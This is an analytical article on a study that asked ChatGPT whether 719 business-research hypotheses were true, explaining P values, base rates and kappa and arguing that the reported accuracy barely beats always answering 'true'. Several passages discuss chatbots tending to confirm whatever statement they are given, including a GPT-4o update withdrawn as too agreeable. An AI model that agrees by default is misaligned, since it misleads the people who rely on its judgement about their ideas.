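# A test of ChatGPT on 719 research hypotheses

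## What it means to ask a chatbot whether a hypothesis is true

In 2024 and 2025, four business-school researchers gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers and asked whether each was true or false. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 80 per cent of the 2025 answers matched the published findings, but only 16.4 per cent matched for hypotheses that the original research had not supported.

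Understanding the gap between those two figures requires knowing what "true" and "false" mean here, which depends on how researchers in these fields test hypotheses.

### Testing a hypothesis

A hypothesis in this literature is a prediction about how one thing affects another. An invented example is that emotional advertising raises purchase intent, which is close to a question that Cicek and colleagues suggest managers ask a chatbot several times. To test it, a researcher might show 100 people an emotional advertisement for a brand of coffee and another 100 a plain one, then ask everyone how likely they are to buy the coffee, on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose the first group averages 4.6 and the second 4.2.

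The advertisement may have caused that difference of 0.4, but so may luck, since two groups of 100 people rarely have exactly the same average even when they watch the same thing. Marketing researchers usually account for luck with a significance test, which *Time to Abandon Null Hypothesis Significance Testing?* (McShane, Bradlow and colleagues, 2023) describes. The researcher assumes that the advertisement has no effect (the null hypothesis) and uses that assumption to compute a P value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. If the P value is below 0.05, the researcher calls the result statistically significant and concludes that the advertisement works. If it is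 above 0.05, the researcher usually concludes that the advertisement does nothing.

That second conclusion does not follow. If people's answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.5 points, the coffee experiment gives a P value of about 0.06, which is not significant. If the researcher had recruited 200 people for each group and found the same difference of 0.4, the P value would have been about 0.008, even though the advertisement would have been no more effective. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a P value starts from the assumption that there is no effect, so it can be evidence against that assumption but never for it. A high P value means that the data would be unsurprising if the advertisement had no effect, but they might be just as unsurprising if it had a modest one.

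Studies often miss real effects. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and even at 90 per cent power, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, one real effect in ten goes undetected. Many experiments on persuasion probably have much less power. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* puts the typical effect of a choice of wording or framing at a correlation of around 0.10, equivalent to a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. With 100 people in each group, a test would detect an effect that small only about three times in ten, so about seven researchers in ten would report that the data did not support a correct hypothesis.

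Evidence of no effect requires a different procedure, such as the equivalence test that Halsey recommends. The researcher decides in advance the smallest difference that would matter, such as half a point on a purchase-intent scale, and tests whether the real difference is smaller than that in either direction. An ordinary non-significant result does not show that the difference is that small.

Cicek and colleagues marked ChatGPT's answers against what researchers had reported. A hypothesis is supported, and counts as "true", if researchers reported a statistically significant result in the predicted direction. Otherwise it is unsupported and counts as "false", though Cicek and colleagues also call such hypotheses "insignificant". They concede that there is "no guarantee" that the labels match the facts. For example, a chatbot that answered "true" about the smaller coffee experiment would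 be marked wrong, even though it might well be right about advertising.

The "true" labels have problems too. McShane and colleagues argue that a single study never settles a question, and give the example of an original study with P = 0.005 and a repeat with P = 0.194. Only the first is significant, but the results are compatible, because if the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap at least this large would turn up about 29 per cent of the time. They also object that authors, editors and reviewers use significance to decide what to publish, which biases published effects upwards. The Journal of Marketing (2025), one of the nine journals that supplied the 719 hypotheses, has since moved away from the significance threshold. From March 2025 it has asked authors to report exact P values and effect sizes and to drop the asterisks that mark significance in tables, which will make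 it harder to label a hypothesis simply true or false.

### Main effects, mediation and moderation

The coffee hypothesis predicts a main effect, in which A changes B. Most business papers also predict how an effect comes about or when it appears.

Mediation means that A changes B by way of C. For example, emotional advertising might make people feel warmer towards the brand, which makes them readier to buy. In the notation of *Power analysis for conditional indirect effects*, *a* is the effect of the advertisement on warmth, *b* is the effect of warmth on purchase intent (holding the advertisement fixed), and the indirect effect is their product. If the advertisement adds 0.5 points of warmth, and each point of warmth adds 0.4 points of intent, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total difference is 0.4, so half of it runs through warmth and half by some other route. Mediation can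 occur even where the total effect is not significant because, as *Environmental and neurodevelopmental contributors to youth mental illness* explains, several paths from A to B may run in opposite directions and cancel out. An advertisement could raise intent through warmth and lower it through irritation.

Moderation means that the effect of A on B depends on D. Suppose the emotional advertisement adds 0.6 points among people who have never tried the coffee and 0.2 among regular buyers. If the two kinds of people are equally common, the main effect is still 0.4. The moderation hypothesis, that emotional advertising works better on newcomers, concerns the gap between 0.6 and 0.2. That gap is also 0.4, but it is much harder to establish because the researcher now compares four groups of 50 people, which doubles the uncertainty. The P value for the gap is about 0.35. The moderation hypothesis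 may therefore end up unsupported by an experiment that, if larger, would easily support the main effect. Knowing that emotional advertising tends to work is of little help in predicting this.

### Where an answer comes from

Suppose somebody types the coffee hypothesis into a chatbot, without providing the paper, and asks whether it is true. The chatbot answers "true". The language model behind it could have arrived at that answer in at least three ways.

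ChatGPT may have recalled the paper, if the text or a summary of it was in the training data. It may have inferred the result from related material, such as other experiments on emotion and buying. Or it may have guessed from the wording. Researchers tend to publish predictions that worked out, so even a model with no information about coffee or advertising is likely to be correct if it answers "true" to anything that sounds like a journal hypothesis.

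Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make the same distinction for simple facts, and argue that accuracy alone reveals little about the source of an error. For example, a model may have stored the fact that the band Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk, a Manchester club, or it may have inferred this after storing only that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. To tell whether a fact is stored, they gave each model the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing word and checked whether the model could supply it. They then asked about the same fact without the passage.

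The strongest of the 13 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer directly, without intermediate reasoning. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Google's Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from much-visited Wikipedia pages, but 63.3 per cent of those from little-visited ones. The result for the fourth hypothesis in a recent marketing article is surely more obscure than most of Wikipedia. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar expectation, that models reproduce references to highly cited papers more faithfully because those papers' details recur more often in training data.

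One way to check whether a model is recalling an answer is to ask for something hard to guess. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), the model received only a paper's reference and its main claim, and had to state the size of the published effect. The researchers flagged a paper as possibly memorised when the answer fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. A lucky guess can also fall within that range, but is much less likely than a lucky guess of "true". Another way is to withhold the source and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that models correctly answered 9 to 15 per cent of questions about a collection of documents without seeing the documents. It attributes about 3 points of that to chance on two-option questions and the rest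 to training data. Every question in the ChatGPT study has two options, so guessing alone can get half of them right.

A test can also let the model decline to give a verdict. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 718 scientific claims and let them answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". Without access to the literature, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on 89 per cent of the 102 claims that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 3 per cent of these claims and was right on 46 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because Ai and colleagues had removed claims that a model could get right without searching. Cicek and colleagues asked for true or false, so guesses and recalled answers look the same in their data.

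Giving a model text to read does not necessarily help. On 406 claims about proteins, Claude agreed with the experts' label 60.3 per cent of the time when given one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2 per cent of the time when given five abstracts from a simple search. Ai and colleagues attribute many of the errors to Claude answering "refute" when it found no explicit support for a claim, which is much the same mistake as reading "not significant" as "false". Their own system, which uses Claude to search repeatedly and keeps a record of the evidence, reached 78 and 80 per cent agreement on the two sets that make up the 406 claims.

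Cicek gives a simpler account of current AI tools in *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release on the study: "They just memorize". The study cannot establish this because it has no test that separates memory from inference or guessing. The low score on unsupported hypotheses suggests otherwise, since a model that had memorised the papers' results would have classified both supported and unsupported hypotheses correctly.

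### One answer out of several

A chatbot's answer is one draw from a range of possible answers. A language model computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next, and the software then picks one, usually with an element of chance. Suppose that for the coffee hypothesis "true" has a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2. Somebody who asks once will probably see "true" and won't know that "false" was possible. Somebody who asks ten times, in separate conversations, can expect about eight "true" answers and two "false", and will get ten "true" answers only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). This is why Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to every question and graded the question by the share that were right. Repeating a question shows how the probability is spread but not whether the favoured answer is correct, because a model can produce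 the same wrong answer every time.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Whether 80 per cent is a good score depends on the base rate, which here is the share of hypotheses in the sample that were supported. If eight out of ten hypotheses were supported, answering "true" every time without reading them would score 80 per cent, the same as the base rate. A sceptical reader who rejected both unsupported hypotheses, but also wrongly rejected two supported ones, would get the same score.

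| Way of answering | Right on the 8 supported | Right on the 2 unsupported | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-true rule | 8 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Sceptical reader | 6 | 2 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Coin toss (on average) | 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the accuracy on supported hypotheses and the accuracy on unsupported ones. For the sceptical reader, that is the average of 75 and 100 per cent. The always-true rule gets 100 and 0, which average to 50 per cent, the same as the coin. If the sample had contained five supported and five unsupported hypotheses, the always-true rule's accuracy would have dropped to 50 per cent, but its balanced accuracy would not have changed.

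Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for this reason, in a setting where the imbalance runs the other way. They compared two automated judges that had to spot rule violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 8.3 per cent were violations. The judge with the higher accuracy, 90 per cent against 85, caught only 57 per cent of the violations, while its rival caught 76 per cent. Balanced accuracy put the rival ahead, by 81 per cent to 75. (Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Cicek and colleagues invoke, instead corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance.)

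A drawback of balanced accuracy is that each answer in the smaller group has a larger effect on the score. In the ten-item example, changing one answer on an unsupported hypothesis moves the score by 25 points, while changing one on a supported hypothesis moves it by about 6.

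## What the study did and what it reported

Mesut Cicek, who teaches marketing at Washington State University, ran the study with three other marketing researchers: Can Uslay, a professor at Rutgers; Sevincgul Ulu, an assistant professor at Southern Illinois University; and Kate Karniouchina, who directs Northeastern University's business school in Oakland. They wanted to find out how often ChatGPT could tell whether research had supported a published hypothesis, and whether it would give the same answer when they asked again. Rutgers Business Review published their 12-page paper in its Fall 2025 issue.

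### Choosing the hypotheses

The hypotheses came from articles published since 2021 in nine journals: the Journal of Advertising, the Journal of Business Research, the Journal of Consumer Marketing, the Journal of the Academy of Marketing Science, the Journal of Consumer Psychology, the Journal of Consumer Research, the Journal of International Marketing, the Journal of Marketing and the Journal of Marketing Research. Eight of these specialise in marketing, advertising or consumer behaviour, though Cicek and colleagues describe the nine as spanning marketing and management. Only the Journal of Business Research is broader, so the sample offers little evidence about how ChatGPT would do on, for example, corporate strategy or personnel management.

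To avoid infringing publishers' copyright, the researchers used only open-access articles, which anyone can read without paying. If this made any difference, it probably helped ChatGPT. An AI company can collect free articles for training more easily than paywalled ones, and a chatbot with web search can open the free ones.

The sample contained 719 hypotheses from 127 articles, or between five and six per article on average. Cicek and colleagues took them from the sections where researchers stated their predictions. They call their sampling "systematic" but do not give the rule for choosing articles or hypotheses. Hypotheses from the same article usually share a topic, and often the same participants, so they tend to succeed or fail together and carry less information than the same number from separate articles would. The paper's significance tests nevertheless treat each hypothesis as an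 independent observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

Cicek and colleagues also classified each hypothesis as a main effect, a mediation or a moderation. The test comparing the three types has 691 degrees of freedom, which with three groups implies 694 hypotheses. The other 25 seem to have dropped out at this stage, and they do not explain why.

### Asking and scoring

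For each hypothesis, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt ten times, asking it to interpret the hypothesis and determine whether it was true or false. They did this in 2024 and again in 2025, for a total of 14,380 answers. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the published finding and 0 otherwise, so each hypothesis scored from 0 to 10 each year.

Suppose ChatGPT answered "true" eight times out of ten to the hypothesis that emotional advertising raises purchase intent. The score would be 8 if the researchers had found a significant effect and 2 if they had not. Accuracy is the average score across all the hypotheses, so an average of 8 out of 10 means 80 per cent.

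### Which models answered

Cicek and colleagues say they used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and Washington State University adds that these were the free versions. Readers can check this against the dates in the table, which come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) and *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024).

| Date | Change for free ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
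| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o arrives, with a limit on messages |
| 18 July 2024 | GPT-4o mini takes the place of GPT-3.5 |
| 16 December 2024 | Web search opens to everyone with an account |
| 14 May 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini becomes the model that answers after a user reaches the GPT-4o limit |
| 3 June 2025 | ChatGPT starts to draw on a user's recent conversations |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model |
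| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 starts to replace GPT-5 |

The 2024 date is plausible. If Cicek and colleagues used the ordinary website, they must have finished by about 18 July, when free users lost access to GPT-3.5.

The 2025 date is harder to reconcile with the model. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-5 mini lists only one version, dated 7 August 2025. A free user in June or July would have had GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini. Either the second run took place in August or later, or another model gave the answers. A late run is possible. The paper cites a news article from 21 October 2025, so Cicek and colleagues were still working on the text then.

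Even in August, a free account did not offer GPT-5 mini alone. According to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), free users could send up to 10 messages every five hours to the full GPT-5, and GPT-5 mini answered after that. To get answers only from GPT-5 mini, a user would have had to use up the allowance first and discard those answers. Free accounts in the early summer of 2024 had a similar problem because they included some access to GPT-4o. Developers can specify a model by name through OpenAI's paid programming interface, but Cicek and colleagues do not report using it or explain how they knew which model had answered. This matters less if one reads the results as a description of free ChatGPT than as a comparison of two particular models.

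The two models also differed in how many of the articles they could have seen in training. Cicek and colleagues used the same hypotheses both times, so all the articles must have existed by mid-2024. GPT-5 mini's training data ends on 31 May 2024 and could have included nearly all of them. GPT-3.5's data probably ended much earlier. When OpenAI reintroduced web browsing for paying users in September 2023, it announced that ChatGPT was "no longer limited to data before September 2021", and GPT-3.5, which had no browsing, presumably kept that limit. If so, GPT-3.5 predicted the results of most of these articles without having seen them, and GPT-5 mini, which may have seen them, did only slightly better. This is some evidence against Cicek's view that current AI tools "just memorize".

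### The published results

ChatGPT's answers matched the published findings 76.5 per cent of the time in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025. The gain is statistically significant (P < 0.001) but small. Cicek and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.138. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

The figure of 0.138 here is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Hypotheses gained an average of 0.35 points out of ten, so the standard deviation must have been about 2.5 points (0.35 ÷ 0.138). Many hypotheses therefore rose or fell by much more than the average, and the losses cancelled most of the gains.

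Cicek and colleagues also convert their percentages into school grades, giving ChatGPT a C+ for 2024 and a B for 2025. They then adjust the 2025 score for guessing, on the assumption that a guesser would get half the answers right. This lowers the score from 80 per cent to 60 and the grade to "barely a D".

ChatGPT did far worse on the hypotheses that researchers had not found support for. It judged these correctly 13.6 per cent of the time in 2024 and 16.4 per cent in 2025. When GPT-5 mini judged an unsupported hypothesis ten times, it answered "true" more than eight times on average.

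The 2024 and 2025 scores correlated at .771 across the 719 hypotheses, so ChatGPT mostly got the same ones right in both years. Cicek and colleagues infer that the model's "reasoning pattern" hardly changed. But the correlation could be high without any reasoning. Two models that answered "true" to everything would both score 10 on every supported hypothesis and 0 on every unsupported one, so their scores would correlate perfectly. Since both of the tested models answered "true" to most unsupported hypotheses, much of the .771 probably comes from the labels, which were the same in both years.

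Accuracy also varied by type of hypothesis. Mediation hypotheses averaged 9.29 out of ten, main effects 8.17 and moderation hypotheses 7.35. The differences were significant in both years, and the pattern did not change significantly between years (P = 0.54). Cicek and colleagues give only one set of averages and do not say whether they cover 2024, 2025 or both.

The last results concern consistency. In 2025, ChatGPT gave ten correct answers for 72.9 per cent of the hypotheses, up from 66.3 per cent the year before.

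### Fluency without understanding

Cicek and colleagues write that the models can replicate "the language of logic but not the logic itself". They conclude that ChatGPT has learned to write about cause and effect without understanding it.

Somebody who understands why emotional advertising works should also have some idea of when it will fail. They would hesitate over a prediction that ignores an obvious complication, and would sometimes notice that a researcher had stretched a plausible theory too far. ChatGPT showed little sign of doing either. It accepted most of the predictions that had failed, and it did worst on moderation hypotheses, where the answer depends on circumstances. It sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions. Its accuracy on unsupported hypotheses rose by less than three percentage points from GPT-3.5 to a GPT-5 model, after more than a year of development.

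Cicek and colleagues think ChatGPT's writing became smoother and more confident, making its errors harder to spot. They worry that managers will mistake fluency for competence. A chatbot that agrees with everything does little harm to a manager with a good idea, but it may encourage a manager with a bad idea to spend money on it.

Cicek and colleagues attribute the low score on unsupported hypotheses to a "predisposition to confirm the statements it is given". Chatbots can be too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for this reason. But GPT-4o is not one of the models they name, and a model that guessed from the wording, or inferred the result from related research, would also answer "true" most of the time.

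To help separate these explanations, one could ask ChatGPT whether emotional advertising raises purchase intent and then, in a new conversation, whether it lowers it. A chatbot that confirms every statement would answer "true" both times, while one that relies on knowledge of advertising would reject the second statement. Cicek and colleagues report no such test, so their data don't show why ChatGPT usually answered "true".

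The study offers even less evidence for its broader claim about understanding. Cicek and colleagues attribute the improvement between 2024 and 2025 to better text processing rather than a better grasp of causes, but true-or-false scores cannot show which of the two produced it.

The results for the three types of hypothesis also do not fit neatly with Cicek and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT copes with simple causal statements but struggles with complicated ones. ChatGPT did better on mediation hypotheses than on main effects, even though mediation hypotheses have more steps. Cicek and colleagues also write that ChatGPT falters when it has to interpret indirect effects, which are what mediation hypotheses describe. Another possible cause of the ranking is that researchers found support for some types more often than for others.

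In Washington State University's press release, Cicek went further, saying the findings suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can truly "think", is farther off than some people predict. Results from two free models, one of them a cheaper version of GPT-5, are weak evidence for that. OpenAI already offered stronger models that spend longer on a question, such as o3-pro, which it released to subscribers in June 2025.

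### Advice to managers

Cicek and colleagues think AI can serve as a "useful first-pass evaluator" when a company plans experiments or simulates a campaign. Their paper ends with five recommendations.

The first is to use AI for speed, not as a substitute for judgement. A brand strategist might ask ChatGPT for alternative explanations of why customers engage with a brand, but a person should check them against theory and market evidence. This follows fairly directly from the results, because a tool that accepts most failed predictions is a poor filter, though it may still be a good source of ideas.

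The researchers' second recommendation is to ask important questions several times and compare the answers. They would make this standard practice in regulated sectors such as finance, healthcare and energy. Repeating a question can reveal inconsistent answers, but it won't reveal an error the chatbot makes every time. A manager who gets ten "true" answers about an advertising campaign that will not work may become more confident in it. The five recommendations do not include asking the chatbot about the opposite claim as well, although that would check more directly for a tendency to confirm.

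The third is to treat AI output as something to test rather than as fact, particularly when interpreting surveys or predicting cultural effects. Cicek and colleagues are more optimistic about structured problems, and suggest that an online shop could use AI to judge whether a "free shipping" message would beat a "limited-time discount". Nothing in the study supports this exception. The researchers did not test ChatGPT on such comparisons, and predicting which of two messages will sell more is much like the hypotheses in their sample.

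Fourth, they advise managers to audit the AI's reasoning by checking which relationships it assumes, which variables it ignores, and whether it reasons the same way in different contexts. This may be good advice, but the study has no data on it because Cicek and colleagues report nothing about ChatGPT's explanations.

Finally, companies should train employees to question AI. If a chatbot claims that price promotions increase sales among all customers, a trained manager would ask whether the effect varies with brand loyalty, the market or the period. The manager would be supplying moderation hypotheses, the type on which ChatGPT scored lowest.

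### Limitations and missing details

Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that the published findings may themselves be wrong, that they asked each question only ten times, and that they tested only ChatGPT. They add that "cursory" trials with more repetitions and with other chatbots gave qualitatively similar results, and that classroom exercises with known answers produced similar error rates. Washington State University also mentions comparable results with other AI tools. None of these accounts includes figures, so readers cannot judge the results.

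The four authors disclose that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the first draft of the abstract, which they all then checked and edited word by word.

The paper omits several details that readers need. The most important is how many of the 719 hypotheses were supported. Without that number, readers can't compare ChatGPT's accuracy with that of a rule that always answers "true". Cicek and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for supported hypotheses.

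They do not print the prompt either, and descriptions of it vary. In the paper, ChatGPT had to determine whether a hypothesis was true or false, while in the university's account it had to determine whether research had upheld the statement. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a D When Judging Scientific Medical Claims* (2026), it judged each claim "based on all prior research".

These are different questions because a claim can be right in general and still lack support in one study, as with the smaller coffee experiment. It is also unclear whether the prompt stayed the same from one year to the next. Cicek and colleagues used identical wording for the ten repetitions, but they say "more optimized prompts" may account for some of the apparent progress.

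The researchers also don't report whether ChatGPT could search the web. By the second run, OpenAI had made search available to all users, and ChatGPT could search without being asked. If search was on, the model could have found the open-access article and looked up the result. The low score on unsupported hypotheses suggests that this seldom happened, and it is also evidence against memorisation. Still, a few successful searches could have raised the 2025 scores.

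Cicek and colleagues also do not say whether they started a new conversation for each of the ten repetitions. The repetitions are independent only if ChatGPT has no access to its earlier answers. Even new conversations might not have ensured this in 2025, because free ChatGPT had by then begun to draw on recent chats unless the user turned that feature off. If it did so here, the second run would look more consistent than it should.

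The study also has no human comparison, which makes ChatGPT's grade of D hard to interpret. Cicek and colleagues could have shown some of the hypotheses to marketing professors, or to the managers they advise, and scored their answers in the same way. A reader commenting on the report by SciTechDaily, a science news site, similarly suggested that people might be just as inconsistent. If marketing professors also accepted most of the unsupported hypotheses, the low score would reflect how hard it is to foresee a failed prediction rather than a particular weakness of ChatGPT.

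### From business journal to health news

The study reached a wider audience in March 2026, when Washington State University issued its press release (on 16 March, according to HealthDay). By then OpenAI had already begun replacing the GPT-5 models in ChatGPT with newer ones.

The release is slightly wrong to put ChatGPT's accuracy at 60 per cent better than chance "in both years". That is correct for 2025, since 80 is 60 per cent more than 50, but in 2024 its accuracy was 53 per cent better than chance.

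News sites introduced larger errors. A day after the release, Petrova (2026) published a detailed account on the psychology news site PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*. She wrote that ChatGPT had given identical answers for only 73 per cent of the statements, and SciTechDaily made the same mistake. That figure counts only the hypotheses that ChatGPT got right all ten times. It leaves out those it got wrong all ten times, for which its answers were also identical. Petrova also reported that ChatGPT did best when one event leads directly to another, which is a main effect, but ChatGPT scored highest on mediation.

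Descriptions of the study's subject also changed as the story spread. Cicek and colleagues wrote about "business research hypotheses". The university's release opens with "hypotheses from scientific papers" and mentions business journals only further down. Petrova identified the journals correctly but began with "basic scientific statements", a poor description of predictions about how consumers respond to brands. A week later, HealthDay warned people who rely on chatbots for "scientific and medical info", and listed among its key takeaways that AI gets a D for evaluating "a scientific or medical claim". Powers Health, a healthcare provider, carried HealthDay's story on its website. But none of the nine journals is medical, and the study does not estimate how often ChatGPT misjudges medical claims.

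## What 80 per cent accuracy means when most hypotheses were supported

Cicek and colleagues do not report how many of the 719 hypotheses were supported, but their other figures imply at least 76 per cent. Always answering "true" would therefore have scored at least 76 per cent, and may have scored higher than ChatGPT.

### Working out the base rate

The calculation is not in the paper, but it needs only two of the paper's numbers. ChatGPT's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on supported hypotheses and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Let *p* be the share of hypotheses that were supported and *s* the accuracy on those. For 2025, the published figures give:

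0.80 = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × 0.164

With two unknowns, this equation has many solutions. But *s* cannot be greater than 1, because no model can be right more than 100 per cent of the time. Setting *s* to 1 gives the smallest possible *p*:

*p* = (0.80 − 0.164) ÷ (1 − 0.164) = 0.76

ChatGPT was right on only 16.4 per cent of the unsupported hypotheses, so to reach 80 per cent overall, at most about 172 of the 719 hypotheses can have been unsupported. If half had been unsupported, its overall accuracy would have been 58 per cent even with a perfect record on the supported ones.

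This assumes that 16.4 per cent is an average over all ten answers to each unsupported hypothesis. That is the natural reading, since Cicek and colleagues call it "accuracy", the word they use for the overall averages. If they meant the share of unsupported hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly all ten times, its average accuracy on them would be higher and the minimum base rate lower. With an average of 25 per cent, for instance, the minimum would be 73 per cent. Rounding matters less, because an overall accuracy between 79.5 and 80.5 per cent changes the minimum by less than a percentage point.

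At least 76 per cent of the hypotheses were supported, so ChatGPT's 80 per cent accuracy was at most about four percentage points better than answering "true" every time. If more than 80 per cent were supported, ChatGPT did worse than that. Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT a C+ for 76.5 per cent accuracy in 2024, and answering "true" every time would have earned about the same grade.

The base rate also helps to explain the improvement from 2024 to 2025. Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses rose by 2.8 percentage points, but these hypotheses made up less than a quarter of the sample, so they account for at most 0.7 points of the 3.5-point overall gain. The rest came from answering "true" to more of the supported hypotheses. ChatGPT must therefore have answered "true" at least two percentage points more often in 2025.

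### Where the 60 per cent comes from

Cicek and colleagues say that their chance-adjusted score of 60 per cent is based on Cohen's kappa. Kappa is a sensible choice, but it does not give 60 per cent for these data.

The two raters here are ChatGPT and the set of published findings. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater says "true". If the papers do so for a share *p* of the hypotheses and ChatGPT for a share *q* of its answers, then:

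chance agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If 80 per cent of the hypotheses were supported, the published accuracy figures imply that ChatGPT answered "true" about 93 per cent of the time. If it had distributed those answers at random, it would have correctly answered "true" for 74.8 per cent of all hypotheses and correctly answered "false" for 1.3 per cent, for a total agreement of about 76 per cent. ChatGPT's actual 80 per cent is only four points better, out of a possible 24, so kappa is about 0.16.

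Cicek and colleagues instead set chance agreement at 50 per cent, which gives (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. That would be correct if either the papers or ChatGPT had said "true" exactly half the time, but both said it far more often. (Statisticians do use a measure that fixes chance agreement at 50 per cent for two options, but they call it Bennett's S.)

The table gives kappa for four possible base rates. All the figures are calculated from the published accuracy for 2025.

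| Hypotheses supported | ChatGPT's accuracy on supported hypotheses | ChatGPT's answers that were "true" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 99% | 95% | 75% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 96% | 93% | 76% | 0.16 |
| 85% | 91% | 90% | 78% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 87% | 87% | 79% | 0.03 |

Kappa is only 0.23 even at the lowest base rate the figures allow, and it would fall to zero at a base rate of about 95 per cent.

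Kappa tends to be lower when one answer dominates, but not as low as ChatGPT's. In a sample where 80 per cent of hypotheses are supported, a model that correctly classifies 80 per cent of the supported ones and 80 per cent of the unsupported ones would have the same accuracy as ChatGPT but a kappa of 0.49, three times as high. Its balanced accuracy would be 80 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for ChatGPT and 50 per cent for a coin toss.

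The figure of 60 per cent has also misled readers. ChatGPT answered correctly 80 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent is its score on a different scale, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 100 for a perfect score. HealthDay reported that ChatGPT "scored 60%" and that its score "dropped to 60%" after the adjustment, as if both figures were on the same scale. A chatbot that was right 60 per cent of the time would score 20 on the adjusted scale. The grade of D is misleading for the same reason, because teachers grade pupils on the share of answers they get right, without subtracting what they could have got by guessing.

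Kappa was even lower in 2024, at about 0.07 if 80 per cent of the hypotheses were supported. The newer model's kappa was more than twice the older one's, but both models performed close to chance.

### What an answer is worth

A manager who asks ChatGPT about a hypothesis on emotional advertising wants to know how much more likely the hypothesis is to be right after a "true" answer from ChatGPT, and doesn't need to know ChatGPT's kappa.

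If 80 per cent of hypotheses like this one are supported, a "true" from ChatGPT raises the chance that this one is supported only slightly, to 82 per cent. ChatGPT answers "true" to almost every hypothesis, so the manager could have predicted its answer before asking.

A "false" is rarer and could be more informative. At a base rate of 80 per cent, ChatGPT gives this answer about 7 times in 100 and is right half the time. A "false" therefore lowers the chance that the hypothesis is supported from 80 to 50 per cent, which is a good reason to re-examine it. But this result is very sensitive to the base rate. ChatGPT's "false" answers were right 83 per cent of the time if 77 per cent of the hypotheses were supported, but only a quarter of the time if 85 per cent were. Without the actual base rate, which is missing, we can't tell whether a "false" from ChatGPT is a serious warning.

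The low score on unsupported hypotheses also doesn't prove that ChatGPT can't tell which hypotheses are more likely to fail. Suppose a marketing professor can roughly tell strong hypotheses from weak ones, and gives the strongest a 95 per cent chance of support and the weakest 60 per cent. If she has to answer true or false and wants to be right as often as possible, she should answer "true" every time, because even the weakest hypothesis is more likely to be supported than not. She would then score zero on unsupported hypotheses.

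ChatGPT may have had similar knowledge that the true-or-false format hid. Cicek and colleagues could have found out by asking for a probability instead. If ChatGPT had given lower probabilities to the hypotheses that failed, it would have shown some ability to tell them from the supported ones, even if every probability was above 50 per cent. The published data do not show whether ChatGPT had this ability or only a habit of agreeing, which is easier to detect with obviously false statements.

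### Why published hypotheses usually succeed

Researchers in many fields report that at least 76 per cent of their hypotheses were supported, so a base rate this high is not unusual, though it may seem high given how unpredictable consumers are.

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined a random sample of 2,434 papers that reported testing a hypothesis, and 84 per cent of them had found support for it. The figure ranged from 70.2 per cent in space science to 91.5 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. Economics and business was also near the top. Its odds of a positive result were about five times those in space science, after adjustment for whether a paper tested one hypothesis or several.

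Marketing journals had a similar record. *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered Species in Marketing?* covers 692 papers that used significance tests and appeared between 1974 and 1989 in the Journal of Marketing, the Journal of Marketing Research and the Journal of Consumer Research. Only 7.8 per cent failed to reject the null hypothesis, and the share of such papers halved from the 1970s to the 1980s. All three are among the nine journals that Cicek and colleagues used, although the articles in their study are at least 30 years newer.

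These percentages probably overstate the base rate in the ChatGPT study. Fanelli counted partial support as positive and looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. Cicek and colleagues took an average of between five and six hypotheses from each article, and a researcher's fifth prediction is often more speculative than the first. Fanelli also found more negative results in papers that tested several hypotheses, as nearly half of the economics and business papers did.

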